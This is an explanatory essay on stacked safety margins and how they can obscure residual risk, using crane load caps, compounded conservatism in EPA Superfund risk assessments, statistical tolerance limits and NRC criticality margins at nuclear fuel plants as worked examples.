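# Stacked safety margins and knowledge of the risk that remains

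## Measured margins, imposed margins and residual risk

A safety margin is the distance between a system's operating conditions and the conditions under which it fails. Builders have always left some strength in reserve, but putting a number on that reserve is a more recent practice. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858, and in the 1860s a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

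In industries that handle serious hazards, tests or calculations yield a limit, and then a regulator, company or site manager often sets a second, stricter one. Crane crews and nuclear fuel plants work this way, and some AI developers now also write buffers into their safety policies. The extra margin usually makes an accident less likely, but that does not settle whether it also leaves the people who run the system less able to say how much risk remains.

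### A crane with two limits

Suppose a manufacturer pulls each of thirty crane hooks of one design on a test bench until it breaks. They break at 50 tonnes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The manufacturer rates the hook at 10 tonnes. (The rating of a real crane also depends on the reach of the boom and the set-up of the machine, so operators read it from a chart. This example uses a single rating.) The manager of a building site then tells the crew to lift nothing heavier than 8 tonnes, 80 percent of the rating.

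The load is the weight hanging on the hook, and the capacity is the load at which the hook breaks. The margin is the capacity minus the load, which is 40 tonnes when the crew lifts 10. The safety factor is the capacity divided by the load, in this case 5. The 40 tonnes are a measured margin, a distance to failure that comes from data and has a stated uncertainty, here the scatter among the thirty hooks. The 2 tonnes between the rating and the manager's limit are an imposed margin, which somebody added by rule or judgement and which has no probability attached. A cap is an imposed margin in the form of a ceiling on operation, and stacked margins are two or more margins on the same limit. The operator is whoever runs the hazardous system and decides how hard to push it, here the crew and its manager.

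Residual risk is the probability and severity of harm after all safeguards and margins are in place. For the crane, this means how often a load will fall with the cap in force, and what or whom it will hit.

Real margins are less clear-cut. The manufacturer could have rated the hook at a quarter of its strength instead of a fifth without contradicting the bench data. Tests can measure the distance between the rated load and the hook's strength, but deciding that this distance is enough is partly a judgement. Some standard factors have more data behind them than others. Chad Morrison, writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), gives the factors for steel as 1.67 against yielding and 2.00 against rupture, and says they come from studies of how each type of failure happens and how probable it is.

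Stacks like the one in the example are ordinary practice. When a crane in the United States hoists workers, the federal workplace regulator, OSHA (2014), requires hooks and rigging hardware that can hold at least five times the intended load, and also limits the total load to 50 percent of the crane's rated capacity. The construction company Kiewit is less strict. Its *On The Spot Lift Plan* (2022) classes any lift above 85 percent of the charted capacity as a critical lift. Other sites also use this category, with their own criteria. At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, the crew needs an approved written plan before starting a critical lift, according to Hanford Site's *Lift Planning* (2025).

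### Why people add the second layer

Ten tonnes is twenty standard deviations below the hooks' average breaking load. If breaking loads follow a normal distribution, the chance of a hook breaking at ten tonnes is negligible. Cranes still drop loads for reasons the bench tests didn't cover, such as a delivery note that understates the weight, ground that gives way, or a sling that someone has rigged wrongly.

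Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to protect against: higher loads than foreseen, worse material than foreseen, imperfect theory of the failure, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Probability can handle much of the first two, but it is limited because the same test results often fit several distribution curves that agree in the middle and differ widely at the extremes, where failures happen. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is wrong.

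His example is a ship that analysts have calculated to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. Nuclear regulators reason similarly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* calls for an extra margin against errors that are unknown or hard to quantify, which the industry also calls an "administrative" or "arbitrary" margin.

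Safety margins can also be convenient. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell start from the advice to drivers to stay three seconds behind the car in front. A driver can follow this advice without taking her attention off the road, but she couldn't do that with a 2.9999-second rule or an instruction to maximise expected utility. The crane's 8-tonne cap is also easy to apply. The crew can compare it with the load indicator and a supervisor can spot a breach, whereas no supervisor can enforce "keep the probability of a dropped load below one in a million". Clausen and Cantwell add that such simplicity often makes a rule less accurate, and that people usually cannot say by how much.

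A buffer also gives people time to respond. Drivers are told to stay three seconds behind the vehicle ahead because two would leave too little time for slow reactions. On a building site, if a load listed at 8 tonnes weighs 9, the indicator will show the excess while the crane is still within its rating, and the crew can set the load down.

### How a stack could erode knowledge

There are three separate ways in which all this could leave operators knowing less, and they call for different remedies.

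If the cap feels generous, the manager has little reason to ask what it achieves, and the residual risk may never be calculated. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* (Thoft-Christensen, 2007) describes the same problem across a whole profession. Until fairly recently, structural codes were based on practices that had worked, without an understanding of all the uncertainties in loads and strengths. Since most structures never collapse, engineers generally do not know how much reserve strength they have. Thoft-Christensen writes that high safety factors, combined with this ignorance, encouraged some engineers and members of the public to believe in absolute safety. A cap can make the problem worse, because a crew that never lifts more than 8 tonnes does not learn how the crane behaves at 9.

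In toxicology, it may be impossible to determine how much risk remains. Regulators commonly divide the dose that does no harm in animals by 100 to set an acceptable daily intake for people. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* explains that this reduces the risk a hundredfold if risk is proportional to dose, but that the reduction may be larger or smaller if it is not. The relationship at very low doses is always unknown.

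In other cases, someone has calculated the risk, or could, but padded numbers hide the result. Thoft-Christensen gives the example of a column that supports six floors, each carrying its maximum load one percent of the time, independently of the others. A designer who adds up the six maxima is preparing for a situation with about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in fifty years. The chance is much higher if the floors tend to fill up together. Someone who later reads the total on the drawing cannot tell how unlikely that load is. Engineers at the Technical University of Munich call such reserves "hidden safety", and in their project *Structural design code of the 21th century* they look for them in the simplified models behind building codes.

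The best description of how organisations produce such numbers is *Design margins in industrial practice* (Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues, 2020), which draws on work with Volvo Trucks between 2013 and 2018. Requirements engineers added safety factors to the targets and gave designers the result without a detailed explanation. Designers then added their own margins, partly to avoid rework if a neighbouring component changed. The groups used different words for these additions, did not disclose the amounts, and risked adding margin to the same thing twice for similar reasons. The study is good evidence that a company can lose track of its stacked margins, but weaker evidence about risk, because it concerned cost and design changes and did not examine whether anyone misjudged the odds of a failure.

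The error can also run towards too little strength. The owner of the molasses tank that burst in Boston in 1919 and killed 21 people had specified a safety factor of 3. The fabricator used thinner steel plate, and the true factor was about 1.8, according to Morrison's account for ASCE. Partial safety factors pad each load and each material strength separately. Thorburn and MacArthur, two engineers writing as the European structural codes came in, thought that too much emphasis on these factors disguises the real risk of failure, because the greatest danger to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction.

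The remaining possibility is that operators know about the extra margin and count on it. A foreman with a 9.5-tonne load and an 8-tonne cap may reason that the rating is 10 tonnes and that the manufacturer surely left some margin above that. Hansson cites research on drivers who went faster or braked later when their cars had better brakes. Volvo Trucks told Eckert and colleagues that it cannot stop customers from loading a truck well beyond its stated maximum, and that it plans safety margins accordingly. Eckert and colleagues do not report why customers do this. If some customers are counting on the hidden margin, they and Volvo are each responding to the other, and neither can learn much from the stated maximum.

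Using up a margin is sometimes reasonable. *Design margins* (Eckert, Isaksson and Earl, 2019) divides a margin into buffer, which covers uncertainty, and excess, which is spare capacity. Buffer turns into excess when the uncertainty shrinks. If the site manager starts weighing every load before the lift, whatever part of the 2 tonnes was there to cover false delivery notes becomes spare, and the crew can use it, but somebody has to know which part that was. Two parties can also use up the same margin. For example, the maintenance planner lengthens the inspection interval because the crew stays under 8 tonnes, while the crew goes over 8 because the crane passes its inspections.

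### Being safer and knowing how safe

In Britain in the early 1970s, structural failures killed about 14 people a year. According to figures that Thoft-Christensen reproduces, an hour of car travel was more than ten thousand times as deadly as an hour of exposure to buildings and other structures. The structures were very safe, even though engineers could not have said how much strength any one of them had in reserve. The engineers knew the average risk from a long record of many structures, but a new type of machine has no such record.

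Clausen and Cantwell describe the distinction in terms of "epistemic risk", the risk of acting on poor knowledge. Someone who follows a safety factor rule is unsure how great the danger is, though it is not necessarily great. In their invented example, a chemical causes blindness in rats. The usual rule divides the harmless dose in rats, 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, by 10, so anything below 0.4 counts as safe for people. A statistical analysis of the same data puts the highest harmless dose for people between about 0.15 and 33. The rule replaces this wide range with a single number that is above the range's lower end.

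Something similar can happen on the building site. Suppose the manager knows from long records that cranes of this type, working up to their full rating, drop one load in 100,000. After loads are capped at 8 tonnes, the manager can still say "at most one in 100,000", provided that lighter loads are never more dangerous than heavier ones. That is true but less precise, because it is now an upper bound rather than an estimate. Moving 40 tonnes of steel in full loads also now takes five lifts instead of four, so the cap makes the site safer only if the risk per lift falls by more than a fifth. It may well fall that much if overloading causes most of the accidents. But if bad rigging causes most of them, the extra lift adds another chance of a mistake, and the cap could make the site slightly more dangerous. The manager cannot tell whether the cap helps without knowing how often cranes drop loads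 when limited to 8 tonnes.

This loss of knowledge can be avoided. If a manager writes down "rating 10, from tests on thirty hooks; cap 8, my own judgement, against false delivery notes", anyone who reads the record can still recover the measured rating. An imposed margin can also come with a measurement. Before a crane hoists workers at a new site, OSHA requires the crew to load the platform and rigging to 125 percent of the platform's rated capacity, hold the load for at least five minutes and have a competent person inspect the equipment. Passing the test proves that the equipment's strength exceeds that load, but doesn't show by how much.

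Even without a buffer, an operator would often not have known the residual risk. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, regard safety factors and probabilistic risk analysis as complements, because in most applications uncertainties prevent the analysis from giving an objective probability of failure. A buffer reduces knowledge of the risk only where it displaces or obscures something that people knew or could have found out.

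### What each kind of evidence can show

Calculation can establish how much risk a stack of margins leaves if its assumptions hold, and whether anyone could work that out from the final number alone. Licensing and operating records show whether regulators and plants kept the measured and imposed parts of a margin separate. Accident investigations can trace how a misjudged margin contributed to one disaster, but because they start from failures, they cannot show how often the same habits did no harm. Researchers can use experiments and field studies to test whether people take more risk when they believe they have a safety margin. AI developers' written rules show which buffers the companies have promised and on what grounds, but not how well their staff understand the risk. The most direct check in AI is to compare what a developer expected of a system with what testing and deployment records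 show it did.

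## What calculation shows about stacked margins

The person who invents an example sets its true failure probability, so a calculation can show how much someone could work out about it from the margins alone.

### Two machines with a safety factor of 2

Two machines each carry a load that averages 100 and have a capacity that averages 200, so both have a safety factor of 2. Load and capacity vary independently and follow normal distributions. The standard deviations of load and capacity are 10 and 20 on the steady machine, and 20 and 60 on the erratic one.

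A machine fails when the load exceeds the capacity. The margin between them averages 100 on both machines, but its standard deviation is √(10² + 20²), or 22.4, on the steady machine and √(20² + 60²), or 63.2, on the erratic one. Engineers divide the average margin by this standard deviation and call the result the reliability index, β:

β = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(SD of capacity² + SD of load²)

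The index is 4.47 for the steady machine, which gives a failure probability of about 4 in a million. It is 1.58 for the erratic machine, which gives a failure probability of about 6 in 100. With the same safety factor, the erratic machine fails nearly 15,000 times as often.

Now suppose that a manager caps the load on both machines, which lowers the average to 80 and leaves the scatter unchanged. The safety factor rises from 2 to 2.5 on both. On the steady machine, where the risk was already tiny, the failure probability falls about a hundredfold, to 4 in 100 million. On the erratic machine it halves, to about 3 in 100. Somebody who knows only the change in the safety factor cannot tell whether the risk has halved or fallen a hundredfold.

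The reliability index is more informative because it includes the scatter, but any error in the estimated scatter makes the index wrong too. If the standard deviation of the steady machine's capacity is 25 instead of 20, the failure probability is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 26 times the first answer. After thirty tests, the number the crane manufacturer ran on its hooks, a standard deviation is still uncertain by roughly that much.

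### Cautious inputs multiplied together

Caution that enters early in a calculation is harder to see than a cap added at the end. It can enter through conservatism, the deliberate choice of inputs or assumptions that overstate the danger. To estimate the cancer risk from a polluted well, an assessor multiplies the concentration of the chemical by its potency, the amount of water people drink and the number of years they drink it, and may pick a high value for each. The result is then more cautious than any single input. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) calls this effect "compounded conservatism" or "creeping safety", and works it out for inputs with lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed.

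The formula is short if the n inputs are independent and equally uncertain. Let σ be the standard deviation of each input's logarithm, and let z be the number of standard deviations between the mean of a normal distribution and the chosen percentile (1.645 for the 95th percentile). On the logarithmic scale, each chosen value lies zσ above its input's median. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the final estimate lies nzσ above the median of the product. But independent errors partly cancel, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only √n·σ. The estimate therefore lies nzσ/(√n·σ) = √n·z standard deviations above the median. This puts it at the percentile Φ(√n·z), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

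| Inputs, each at its 95th percentile | Percentile of the final estimate | Chance that the estimate is too low | Chance if one simply multiplies the 5 percents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

Some critics of risk assessment used the shortcut in the last column. The risk analyst Adam Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), explained that the shortcut is wrong because it counts only the cases in which every input is too low at once, although one badly underestimated input can make the whole estimate too low. But Finkel compared his own figure for three inputs with the critics' figure for five, which exaggerates their error. For three inputs, the shortcut is wrong by a factor of about 17.

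The percentile in the table does not depend on how uncertain the inputs are, but the size of the overestimate does. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore also uses the ratio of the stacked estimate to the actual value at the intended percentile. With three equal lognormal inputs at their 95th percentiles, this ratio is about 3 if each input is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, and about 29 if the factor is 25. When Cullen applied both measures to five published simulations, the compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

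Compounding is also weaker when one input is much more uncertain than the rest. Suppose the logarithm of one input varies ten times as much as that of each of two others. Setting all three at their 95th percentiles then puts the result at only about its 97.5th percentile. If the assessor instead leaves the uncertain input at its median and keeps the other two at their 95th percentiles, the result is at about its 63rd. The US Environmental Protection Agency made this argument in a 2004 staff paper, *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, pointing out that inputs rarely vary by the same amount. In its assessments of waste sites, the concentration of the chemical usually varies most, and assessors use a cautious estimate of its average while setting one or more of the steadier inputs at a high percentile.

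Calling a default value "conservative" doesn't indicate how large its safety margin is, and the margins can differ widely. In *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models*, Dawoud and Purucker (1996) compared EPA's defaults with distributions from the research literature. EPA assumed that a resident stays 30 years at one address, while home owners stay 11.4 years on average, and that an adult drinks 2 litres of the water a day, against an average of 1.26. In the paper's distributions, 30 years is at about the 93rd percentile and 2 litres at about the 88th. If the two are independent, their product is at about the 97th, not far above the 90th to 95th that EPA was aiming for. For soil, however, EPA assumed that an adult swallows 100 milligrams a day, which is twice the maximum in the range that Dawoud and Purucker adopted.

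### The dispute over toxic chemicals

These calculations mattered for Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA had decided that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed at a site should face a cancer risk above its target. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, objected that EPA's guidance told assessors to combine so many cautious inputs that clean-ups would protect people far more than this goal required.

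Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, examined 141 sites and found that EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average inputs would have given. With average inputs, more than 40 percent of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where EPA could choose whether to require one. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *Perils of Prudence*, warned that if some estimates are much more cautious than others, regulators will control small risks strictly and tolerate larger ones, which could leave the public with more risk than realistic estimates would have.

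The figure of 27 is a ratio between two calculations and is not based on a count of actual cancers. Finkel had argued in 1989 that nobody would ever be able to test such estimates against human experience, and that critics were wrong to assume the lower number was more accurate. Some supposedly cautious assumptions can understate risk. Assessors usually assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose, which many considered the most conservative plausible choice. For vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a line through the results at high doses gave a potency nine times lower than a line through the results at low doses. The enzyme that turns vinyl chloride into a carcinogen becomes saturated at high doses, so the high-dose animal results understate the chemical's potency.

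Assessments also left out some factors that raise risk. They treated everyone as equally susceptible, while Finkel's preliminary work suggested that 5 percent of people might be about 25 times as susceptible to carcinogens as the average person. They often ignored the vapour that people breathe in the shower, which can matter more than the water they drink. A safety margin in one part of the calculation may offset an omission in another, and removing only the margin would then make the estimate less accurate.

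He also showed that an estimate can be very unlikely to be too low and still be lower than the average. If a risk has a median of 10 and is uncertain by a factor of 25 either way, its mean is about 36.5, because the rare high values pull it up. For a product of three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 100, the mean lies at about the 98th percentile. A regulator who picked the 95th percentile of that product would be underestimating the average harm. EPA's staff paper gives a simpler case with 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the others 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, but the mean is 19.47. (The staff paper prints it as 1.947, a slip of the decimal point.)

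Cautious estimates can also vary less from study to study. In an example that Finkel took from a critic, two laboratories run the same animal test and their results differ by a single tumour. The best estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 174, while the upper confidence limits differ by 25 percent. The margin between the best estimate and the upper limit comes from the data and usually shrinks as more data arrive, whereas a fixed factor of ten does not change.

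Finkel conceded, however, that conservatism hides how likely each risk estimate is to be too low. A regulator may compare two estimates without knowing that one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and the other a 1 in 10 chance, and could then spend money on the smaller risk. His defence is therefore a good answer to the claim that the estimates are far too high, but it does not help a manager who wants to know how far off a particular estimate is.

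The argument continued in a National Research Council committee that was reviewing EPA's methods. The committee could not agree on when EPA should give up a default assumption, and its 1994 report included two opposing appendices. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel proposed that EPA start from the most cautious model that scientists find plausible, and keep it until a general scientific consensus supports replacing it. He wanted EPA to then measure the uncertainty in the inputs, so that the deciding official could openly choose how cautious to be. He opposed applying a standard safety factor to a best estimate because officials would not know what they were guarding against, and some decisions would be much more cautious than they intended and others much less, as with the two machines.

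McClellan and North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that whoever picks the cautious assumptions ends up making the policy. They wanted assessors to report the full range of possible risks with their probabilities, and to leave the choice of how cautious to be to officials, who would have to explain it. Both sides used the example of a traveller with a plane to catch. Finkel said she would want a cautious estimate of the journey time, since being ten minutes late is worse for her than being ten minutes early. McClellan and North thought she would rather choose her own margin after hearing that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance that traffic adds 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5 percent chance that the drive takes over an hour.

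They also gave a case in which research replaced cautious assumptions. Under EPA's default assumptions, the upper bound on the cancer risk from breathing formaldehyde at 1 part per million was 0.016. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the DNA of rats cut it to 0.0028, and measurements in monkeys cut it to 0.00033, about a fiftieth of the original figure. Nobody could have worked out the size of that reduction from the original figure alone. The lower bound was zero in all three estimates.

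The two sides disagreed less about disclosure than about who should choose the model, since Finkel also wanted EPA to report uncertainty in the inputs. Ten years later, EPA staff still had to admit in their staff paper that without a detailed uncertainty analysis they could not tell where in the plausible range the agency's estimates lay. They added that no overall degree of protection could be stated. Because the paper otherwise defends the agency's methods, this is strong evidence that stacked caution can leave an organisation unable to say how much risk remains. The paper also shows that EPA lacked an uncertainty analysis, which it could have done without being any less cautious.

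### Limits that come with a probability

Engineers can set a cautious limit and know how cautious it is. For example, they might have a computer model that predicts the peak fuel temperature in a reactor accident, but be unsure of several inputs. They run the model 59 times, each time drawing a random value for each uncertain input from its distribution, and use the highest of the 59 temperatures as their limit. This limit covers less than 95 percent of the possible outcomes only if all 59 runs fell in the lower 95 percent, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that their limit covers at least 95 percent of outcomes. They need at least 59 runs because with 58 the chance would be 5.1 percent.

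Statisticians call this a tolerance limit, a bound that covers a stated share of cases with a stated confidence. It does not require the data to follow a normal distribution or any other particular curve. The crane manufacturer could also set a tolerance limit from its thirty hooks, though a weaker one. With 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of hooks of that design are stronger than the weakest of the thirty.

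Conformal prediction, a method from machine learning, uses similar reasoning. For example, a crew might use a program that estimates the weight of a crane load from a photograph. They test the program on 19 loads it has not seen before, and its largest error is 0.6 tonnes. If the next load comes from the same mix, each of the twenty errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the next error has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 0.6 tonnes. The crew can therefore add 0.6 tonnes to the program's estimate, and the load will weigh no more than that total at least 95 percent of the time.

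This takes only 19 cases instead of 59 because the guarantee is weaker. The 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 loads the crew might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a bound that covers noticeably fewer cases. Both methods also require future cases to resemble the sample. If the crew checked the program on dry steel and the site switches to wet timber, the guarantee for the 0.6 figure no longer holds. The reactor engineers' 59 runs also all use the same equations, so if the modellers left out a way for the fuel to overheat, it will be missing from every run.

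### Adding a fixed distance

Suppose the highest of the 59 temperatures is 1,100 degrees, and the engineers add 50 degrees to be safe. Unlike the tolerance limit of 1,100, the added 50 degrees has no probability attached to it. It may cover nearly all the outcomes above 1,100 if the possible temperatures are tightly bunched, or hardly any if a few of them are extremely high. The engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that 1,150 degrees covers at least 95 percent of outcomes, but they could already say that about 1,100. Nuclear fuel plants face the same difficulty when they add an administrative margin to a calculated subcritical limit, which is meant to prevent a self-sustaining chain reaction.

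As with the crane's cap, a later analyst can subtract the 50 degrees only if the engineers' records list them separately. If the records give only 1,150, the analyst cannot tell whether that means 1,100 plus 50, 1,120 plus 30, or 1,050 plus two separate additions of 50. Likewise, anyone with a list of the cautious inputs and their percentiles can redo the calculation with medians, but nobody can do so from the final number alone. Even perfect records do not give the probability of exceeding 1,150, which depends on how the temperatures above 1,100 are distributed.

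Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a common fault, such as a power cut, disables both 1 time in 1,000, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 900. Adding a third such safeguard that depends on the same power supply lowers the rate only to about 1 in 1,000, although a calculation that ignored the common fault would give 1 in a million.

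A shared error also removes the extra protection gained by combining conservative inputs. Three independent inputs at their 95th percentiles leave a 1 in 460 chance that the estimate is too low. If the three always err in the same direction and to the same degree, the chance is 1 in 20, the same as for one input. In a realistic case that Finkel mentions, an assessor overlooks one of the ways a chemical reaches people and so may underestimate both the concentration and the number of people exposed.

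The crane has a similar weakness. If its load indicator reads a third too low, it will show 8 tonnes, exactly the manager's cap, when the hook is carrying 12. The crew will have exceeded both the cap and the manufacturer's rating. The hook's reserve of strength remains, because it does not depend on the indicator.

### When nothing fails

A large safety margin makes failures rare, so operators have few to learn from. Suppose a crew has made n lifts without dropping a load. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n, that rate is close to 3/n. After 300 clean lifts, the crew can conclude only, at the same confidence, that it drops fewer than one load in 100. To show that it drops fewer than one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 clean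 lifts. The same arithmetic explains why companies would need so many miles to prove automated driving safe. It also explains the 59 runs, since 3/59 is about 5 percent.

A cap increases the number of failure-free operations needed to show how low the failure rate is. Before the cap, the steady machine fails about 4 times in a million operations, and its operator would need around 775,000 operations without a failure to show that the rate is no higher. After the cap, the true rate is about a hundred times lower, and showing that would take about 75 million. For most of that time, an operator will have recorded no failures whether the cap makes a large difference or none.

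Testing hooks until they break teaches more quickly than counting safe lifts. Thirty lifts without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, whereas breaking thirty hooks on a bench shows how strong the hooks are and how much their strength varies. An operator can therefore keep a wide margin at work and measure the distance to failure in separate tests. However, someone has to pay for the tests, and a cautious rule can change who is willing to. Finkel noted in 1989 that if a regulator promises to use only the animal study that shows the highest risk, a company that already has one bad result has almost no reason to fund another. McClellan and North feared that Finkel's own proposal would also discourage research, because new findings would have to meet too high a standard before they could replace a cautious default.

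In his 1994 appendix, Finkel argued that the incentive could also work the other way. A company that faces an expensive rule based on a cautious assumption has good reason to pay for research that might overturn the assumption. He and some other committee members believed that over the previous decade scientists had put far more effort into testing whether chemicals were less dangerous than EPA assumed than into testing whether they were more dangerous. If so, cautious assumptions can prompt people to measure the margin, but mostly where they expect the result to save them money.

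## What licensing and operating records show

Factories that make nuclear fuel must keep their uranium from starting a chain reaction, and they need a licence that limits how close each process may come to one. The formula for this limit has separate terms for the measured and imposed margins, so anyone with the figures can see how much each adds to the total margin.

### One limit with both margins in it

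When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The effective multiplication factor, k, is the ratio of the neutrons a system produces to those it loses through absorption and leakage. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. If k is 1, the reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the system critical. A tank or drum that goes critical by accident gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby.

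Engineers usually calculate k with a computer code, and the result has to stay below a ceiling:

upper subcritical limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − minimum margin of subcriticality

The bias is the code's systematic error. Engineers estimate it by using the code to model benchmark experiments, in which a laboratory brought fissile material to the point where k was 1, and comparing the results. If the code gives 0.995 on average, the bias is −0.005. This error is in the dangerous direction because it makes a critical system look slightly subcritical. The bias uncertainty comes from the scatter of the results and from errors in the experiments themselves. The experiments need to be similar to the process planned for the plant, as Clarity, Marshall and colleagues explain in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

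The bias and its uncertainty come from experiments, while the minimum margin of subcriticality is imposed. Suppose the bias is −0.005, its uncertainty is 0.010 and the imposed margin is 0.05. The limit is then 0.935, which is 0.065 below critical. The experiments account for 0.015 of that distance, and the imposed margin accounts for the remaining 77 percent.

In practice the imposed share can be larger still. *Validation of KENO V.a* (Dranga and Masala, 2011) reports tests of a widely used code at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, where the imposed margin was also 0.05. For 63 experiments with highly enriched uranium, the code and its newer library of nuclear data gave an average k of 0.9991 with an uncertainty of 0.0046. Subtracting the uncertainty and the imposed margin gives a limit of 0.9445, so the imposed margin accounts for 90 percent of the distance between the limit and 1. With the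 older library the limit would have been 0.9409. Better nuclear data therefore raised the limit by 0.0036, about 7 percent of the imposed margin.

The measured part also involves some judgement. Dranga and Masala did not know how independent the experiments in a set were, so they set the number of independent experiments in their formula to one. Counting all 63 as independent would have made the uncertainty about eight times smaller.

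Their caution was reasonable, because laboratories often run a series of experiments in the same building with the same materials and instruments, so one faulty measurement can affect the whole series. In *Upper Subcritical Calculations Based on Correlated Data*, Sobes, Rearden and colleagues calculated how this affects the limit. They took 30 experiments from an earlier validation study and assumed, for illustration, that the experiments shared 10 percent of their uncertainty. The limit fell by 0.0045 on average. Nobody had established how much uncertainty these experiments really shared, and estimates for similar experiments ranged from almost nothing to 80 percent.

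An engineer who wrongly treated the experiments as independent would have set the limit too high while believing it carried 95 percent confidence. An imposed margin of 0.05 would have covered an error of 0.0045 eleven times over. This is a strong argument for keeping an imposed margin even when the measured one is statistically well supported.

### What the regulator says the imposed margin is for

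In 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued ISG-10, guidance for staff who review licences for enrichment and fuel fabrication plants. It describes the imposed margin as covering errors in the calculation of k that are unknown or hard to quantify. Until then, reviewers had almost no guidance on how large the margin should be, and the NRC had approved significantly different values for different plants. One NRC review manual required plants to justify their margin, but also stated that 0.05 was generally acceptable without further justification if the bias and its uncertainty were negligible. ISG-10 recommended deleting the statement about 0.05.

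A margin of 0.05 still needs little justification at a typical plant that handles low-enriched uranium, if the plant has properly validated its code against enough experiments that resemble its processes and uses no unusual materials. The NRC accepts 0.05 mainly because reviewers had generally accepted it before.

The NRC requires more evidence for a smaller margin and will not accept one below 0.02. This minimum has a firmer basis, because physicists generally know the underlying nuclear data to no better than 1 or 2 percent, and users have found errors in the codes that changed k by about as much. But the 0.02 has no stated probability either, and the NRC concedes that larger undiscovered errors are possible.

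Plants can argue for a smaller margin on physical grounds. A finished fuel assembly, for example, has a fixed shape and has passed strict quality checks. Physicists have studied such assemblies extensively and know from reactor experience that a single flooded one is subcritical, so they have evidence beyond the calculation. Uranium in solution or powder can change form, and physicists have usually studied it less closely.

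The NRC does not accept statistical arguments for a particular margin. Some plants calculated their limit twice, once with an imposed margin they had chosen and once as a tolerance limit without one. When the first limit was lower, they argued that the margin must be large enough. The NRC replied that the comparison shows only that the margin covers the statistical uncertainties in the tolerance limit. Both methods could omit the same systematic error, which is the kind of error the margin is meant to cover.

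The imposed margin can therefore hardly ever be given a probability, because any error that can be quantified belongs in the bias or the bias uncertainty. In practice, however, the margin may also cover known sources of uncertainty. An appendix to ISG-10 lists twelve, such as manufacturing tolerances and the use of the code outside the range of the experiments, and a plant that has not accounted for all of them may enlarge its imposed margin instead. Two licences can then contain the same 0.05 even though one plant has quantified all twelve sources and the other relies on the margin to cover several of them.

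ISG-10 also acknowledges a small residual risk that a process is critical although the calculation shows it to be subcritical. This risk grows as the imposed margin shrinks, but the NRC says it "cannot in general be quantified". Removing the 0.05 margin would not make it quantifiable, because a plant's engineers would know no more about the undiscovered errors in their code, and they would have less protection against them.

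The NRC warns that people often mistake the margin for an allowance for process variations, such as an overfilled vessel, when it covers only errors in the calculation. A vessel of dry uranium oxide powder may have a k far below 1 yet need only water to become critical, while natural uranium in ordinary water may have a k close to 1 but can never reach it. A manager who ranked the two by their distance from the limit would worry about the wrong one. The powder's risk depends on whether water can get in, which an extra 0.05 of margin does not change.

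### Exchanging one margin for another

A fuel plant has margins beyond the two in the formula. Engineers often model a process as more dangerous than it is. They may assume a solution has the worst possible concentration, leave out steel that would absorb neutrons, or surround the equipment with an imaginary inch of water that reflects neutrons back in. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, such practices generally add at least several percent to the calculated k, so the resulting margin can be as large as the imposed one.

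The margin from a plant's cautious models and the imposed margin add up, and ISG-10 allows plants to exchange one for the other. Suppose the models contribute 0.02 and the imposed margin is 0.05, for a total of 0.07. If the plant switches to models that contribute 0.04, it can ask to reduce the imposed margin to 0.03, which keeps the total the same. The NRC expects the review of such a request to be straightforward.

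The plant has to quantify its caution in terms of k. It may count only the margin left after allowing for manufacturing tolerances and credible process variations, and it has to guarantee, for example through a licence condition, that this margin will last as long as the plant does. A plant that runs its processes below their calculated limits, or uses a stricter confidence level than the usual 95 percent, can claim credit for that on similar terms. These rules address the problem of undisclosed margins that Eckert and colleagues found at Volvo Trucks, because a fuel plant has to determine and record the size of a margin before using it up.

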